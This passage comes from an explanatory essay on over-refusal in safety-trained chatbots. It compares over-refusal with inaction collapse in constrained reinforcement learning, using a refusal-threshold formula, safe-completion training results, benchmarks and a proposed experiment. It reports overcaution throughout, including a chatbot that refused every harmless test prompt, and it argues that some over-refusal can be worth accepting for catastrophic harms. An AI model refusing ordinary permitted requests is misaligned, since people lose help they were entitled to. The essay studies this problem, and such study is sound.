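| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With an adaptive multiplier, the refusal could outscore the list at a high λ because the cost model rated it safer. Here the list already has the maximum safety score, so refusing can't score higher on safety, and no weight grows during training. Errors in the safety score can still cause over-refusal. If the grader wrongly gave the list a safety score below 0.56, the refusal with safety advice would score higher.

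Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe responses scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher on malicious ones.

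That last gain partly reflects the scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a response with concrete, appropriate alternatives. The gain is good evidence that refusals became more useful but weak evidence that over-refusal fell. The smaller gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to over-refusal, although it too measures helpfulness rather than how often the model refused.

Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completion training, had a similar lead over o3, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

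*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses. Its own method keeps the model's decision to refuse but is meant to make the refusal more constructive.

### What over-refusal shares with inaction collapse

In both failures, the agent has a safe default that takes no skill. A robot can stand still, and a chatbot can give nearly the same refusal to any prompt, whereas a useful answer has to fit the question.

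The default becomes attractive when the safety signal outweighs the reward for helping. Suppose a chatbot treats a prompt as harmful with probability p. Refusing a harmless prompt loses δ points of reward, and answering a harmful one loses H points of safety, weighted by λ. Refusal has the higher expected score when

pλH > (1 − p)δ, or p > δ/(δ + λH).

With δ = 3 and H = 6, the chatbot should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 33 per cent at λ = 1, 9 per cent at λ = 5 and 2.4 per cent at λ = 20. If it gives the question about the Python process a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, it answers at λ = 5 and refuses at λ = 20.

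The threshold also falls when refusing a harmless prompt loses little reward. If λ stays at 1 but the loss is only 0.1 points, the threshold is 1.6 per cent. Mu and colleagues' first reward model had this problem because it barely distinguished refusals from helpful answers. The same behaviour can therefore come from a penalty that has grown too large or from a reward for helping that is too small.

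Evaluations that count only harm can miss both over-refusal and inaction collapse. Mu and colleagues' first chatbot had a perfect safety score, just as a robot that never moves can have no cost violations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that not all safety training for language models uses an adaptive multiplier. Safe RLHF and some related methods adjust λ during training, but Bianchi and colleagues used only examples, and Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards have fixed weights. Without an adaptive multiplier, there is no windup or overshoot of λ for PID control to correct.

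Refusals also depend on the prompt. A robot that has collapsed into inaction stands still throughout its task, whereas an over-refusing model may answer nearly all ordinary questions. Even on borderline prompts, a model's behavior can change without further training. In *AOR-Bench*, average over-refusal fell across all models when they received a written description of the background along with the audio, so they had evidently not lost the ability to answer. Changing the general instructions that accompany each query also changed the rate, though not in a consistent direction.

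Supervised examples can directly teach a model to refuse, but they can also help remove refusals. An idle robot may have to rediscover useful movement by chance, whereas a developer can show a chatbot good answers to harmless questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to reduce false refusals. Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety, so the right mix of training data depends on model size.

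Finally, some chatbots use a separate filter that blocks prompts or responses, so a refusal may not come from the language model. Meta measured violations and false refusals for its largest Llama 3 model with and without such a filter, called Llama Guard. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. A refusal by a proprietary model in that index could therefore come from a filter, in which case changing the model's training would not remove it.

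### What would show a common cause?

To link over-refusal to an overreacting multiplier, researchers would need to record λ, the average cost, and the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless prompts throughout training. Refusals would have to rise after λ spiked. If they stayed high after λ returned to its balancing value, the run would match the full pattern of inaction collapse.

Even that sequence could be a coincidence, since the prompts or the cost model's errors may also change as the chatbot learns. The researchers should therefore repeat the run with the same starting model, data, reward model and cost model, and change only the multiplier's update rule, for example by adding a proportional term to damp it. If damping prevents the lasting rise in refusals across several random seeds, the multiplier's overshoot is the likely cause, provided the damped model is about as safe as the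 original. Otherwise it may refuse less because training penalised harm less.

If refusals rise just as much in the damped runs, the examples or scoring models are the more likely cause. Correcting the scores while leaving the multiplier's update rule unchanged would test that explanation. Researchers should also start counting refusals before reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning may already have made the model too cautious.

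The test needs enough prompts to detect a modest change. A rise in refusals from 4 to 8 per cent is only about 1.2 standard errors with 100 prompts, so it could easily be chance, but about 2.4 standard errors with 400. The set should include ordinary requests as well as lookalikes, to show whether the model has become cautious about a few topics or has stopped helping more generally.

Han's experiments, described in the previous section, used adaptive multipliers but produced few refusals of harmless prompts, and they did not test damping. Mu and colleagues' chatbot refused every harmless test prompt, even though its training used no adaptive multiplier.

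### Is some over-refusal worth accepting?

For severe harms, a low threshold for refusing may be correct. If helping with a biological weapon is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless biology question, refusing is better under the formula above whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.01 per cent. Many harmless questions would exceed that threshold. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than compliance for the same reason.

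The calculation assumes that the model can only answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues tested partial answers on 620 prompts related to biological risks. In their controlled comparison, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point out of 4. GPT-5 Thinking still gave some unsafe responses, but 14.7 per cent of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

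The *RefusalBench* results also suggest that a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing most harmless ones, since Grok 4.20 refuses only 3 per cent of the harmless ones. However, when the potential harm is catastrophic, raising the refusal rate for clearly dangerous prompts from 95 to 99.9 per cent could justify many unnecessary refusals. Clearly dangerous prompts are also an easier test than requests that hide a harmful purpose, as o3's two responses about the firework compound illustrate.

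A developer who accepts this trade-off can limit it to the topics that need it. Han's separate limit on refusals suggests one way. Training could allow a model to refuse, say, 20 per cent of harmless questions about dangerous pathogens but only 1 per cent of other harmless questions.
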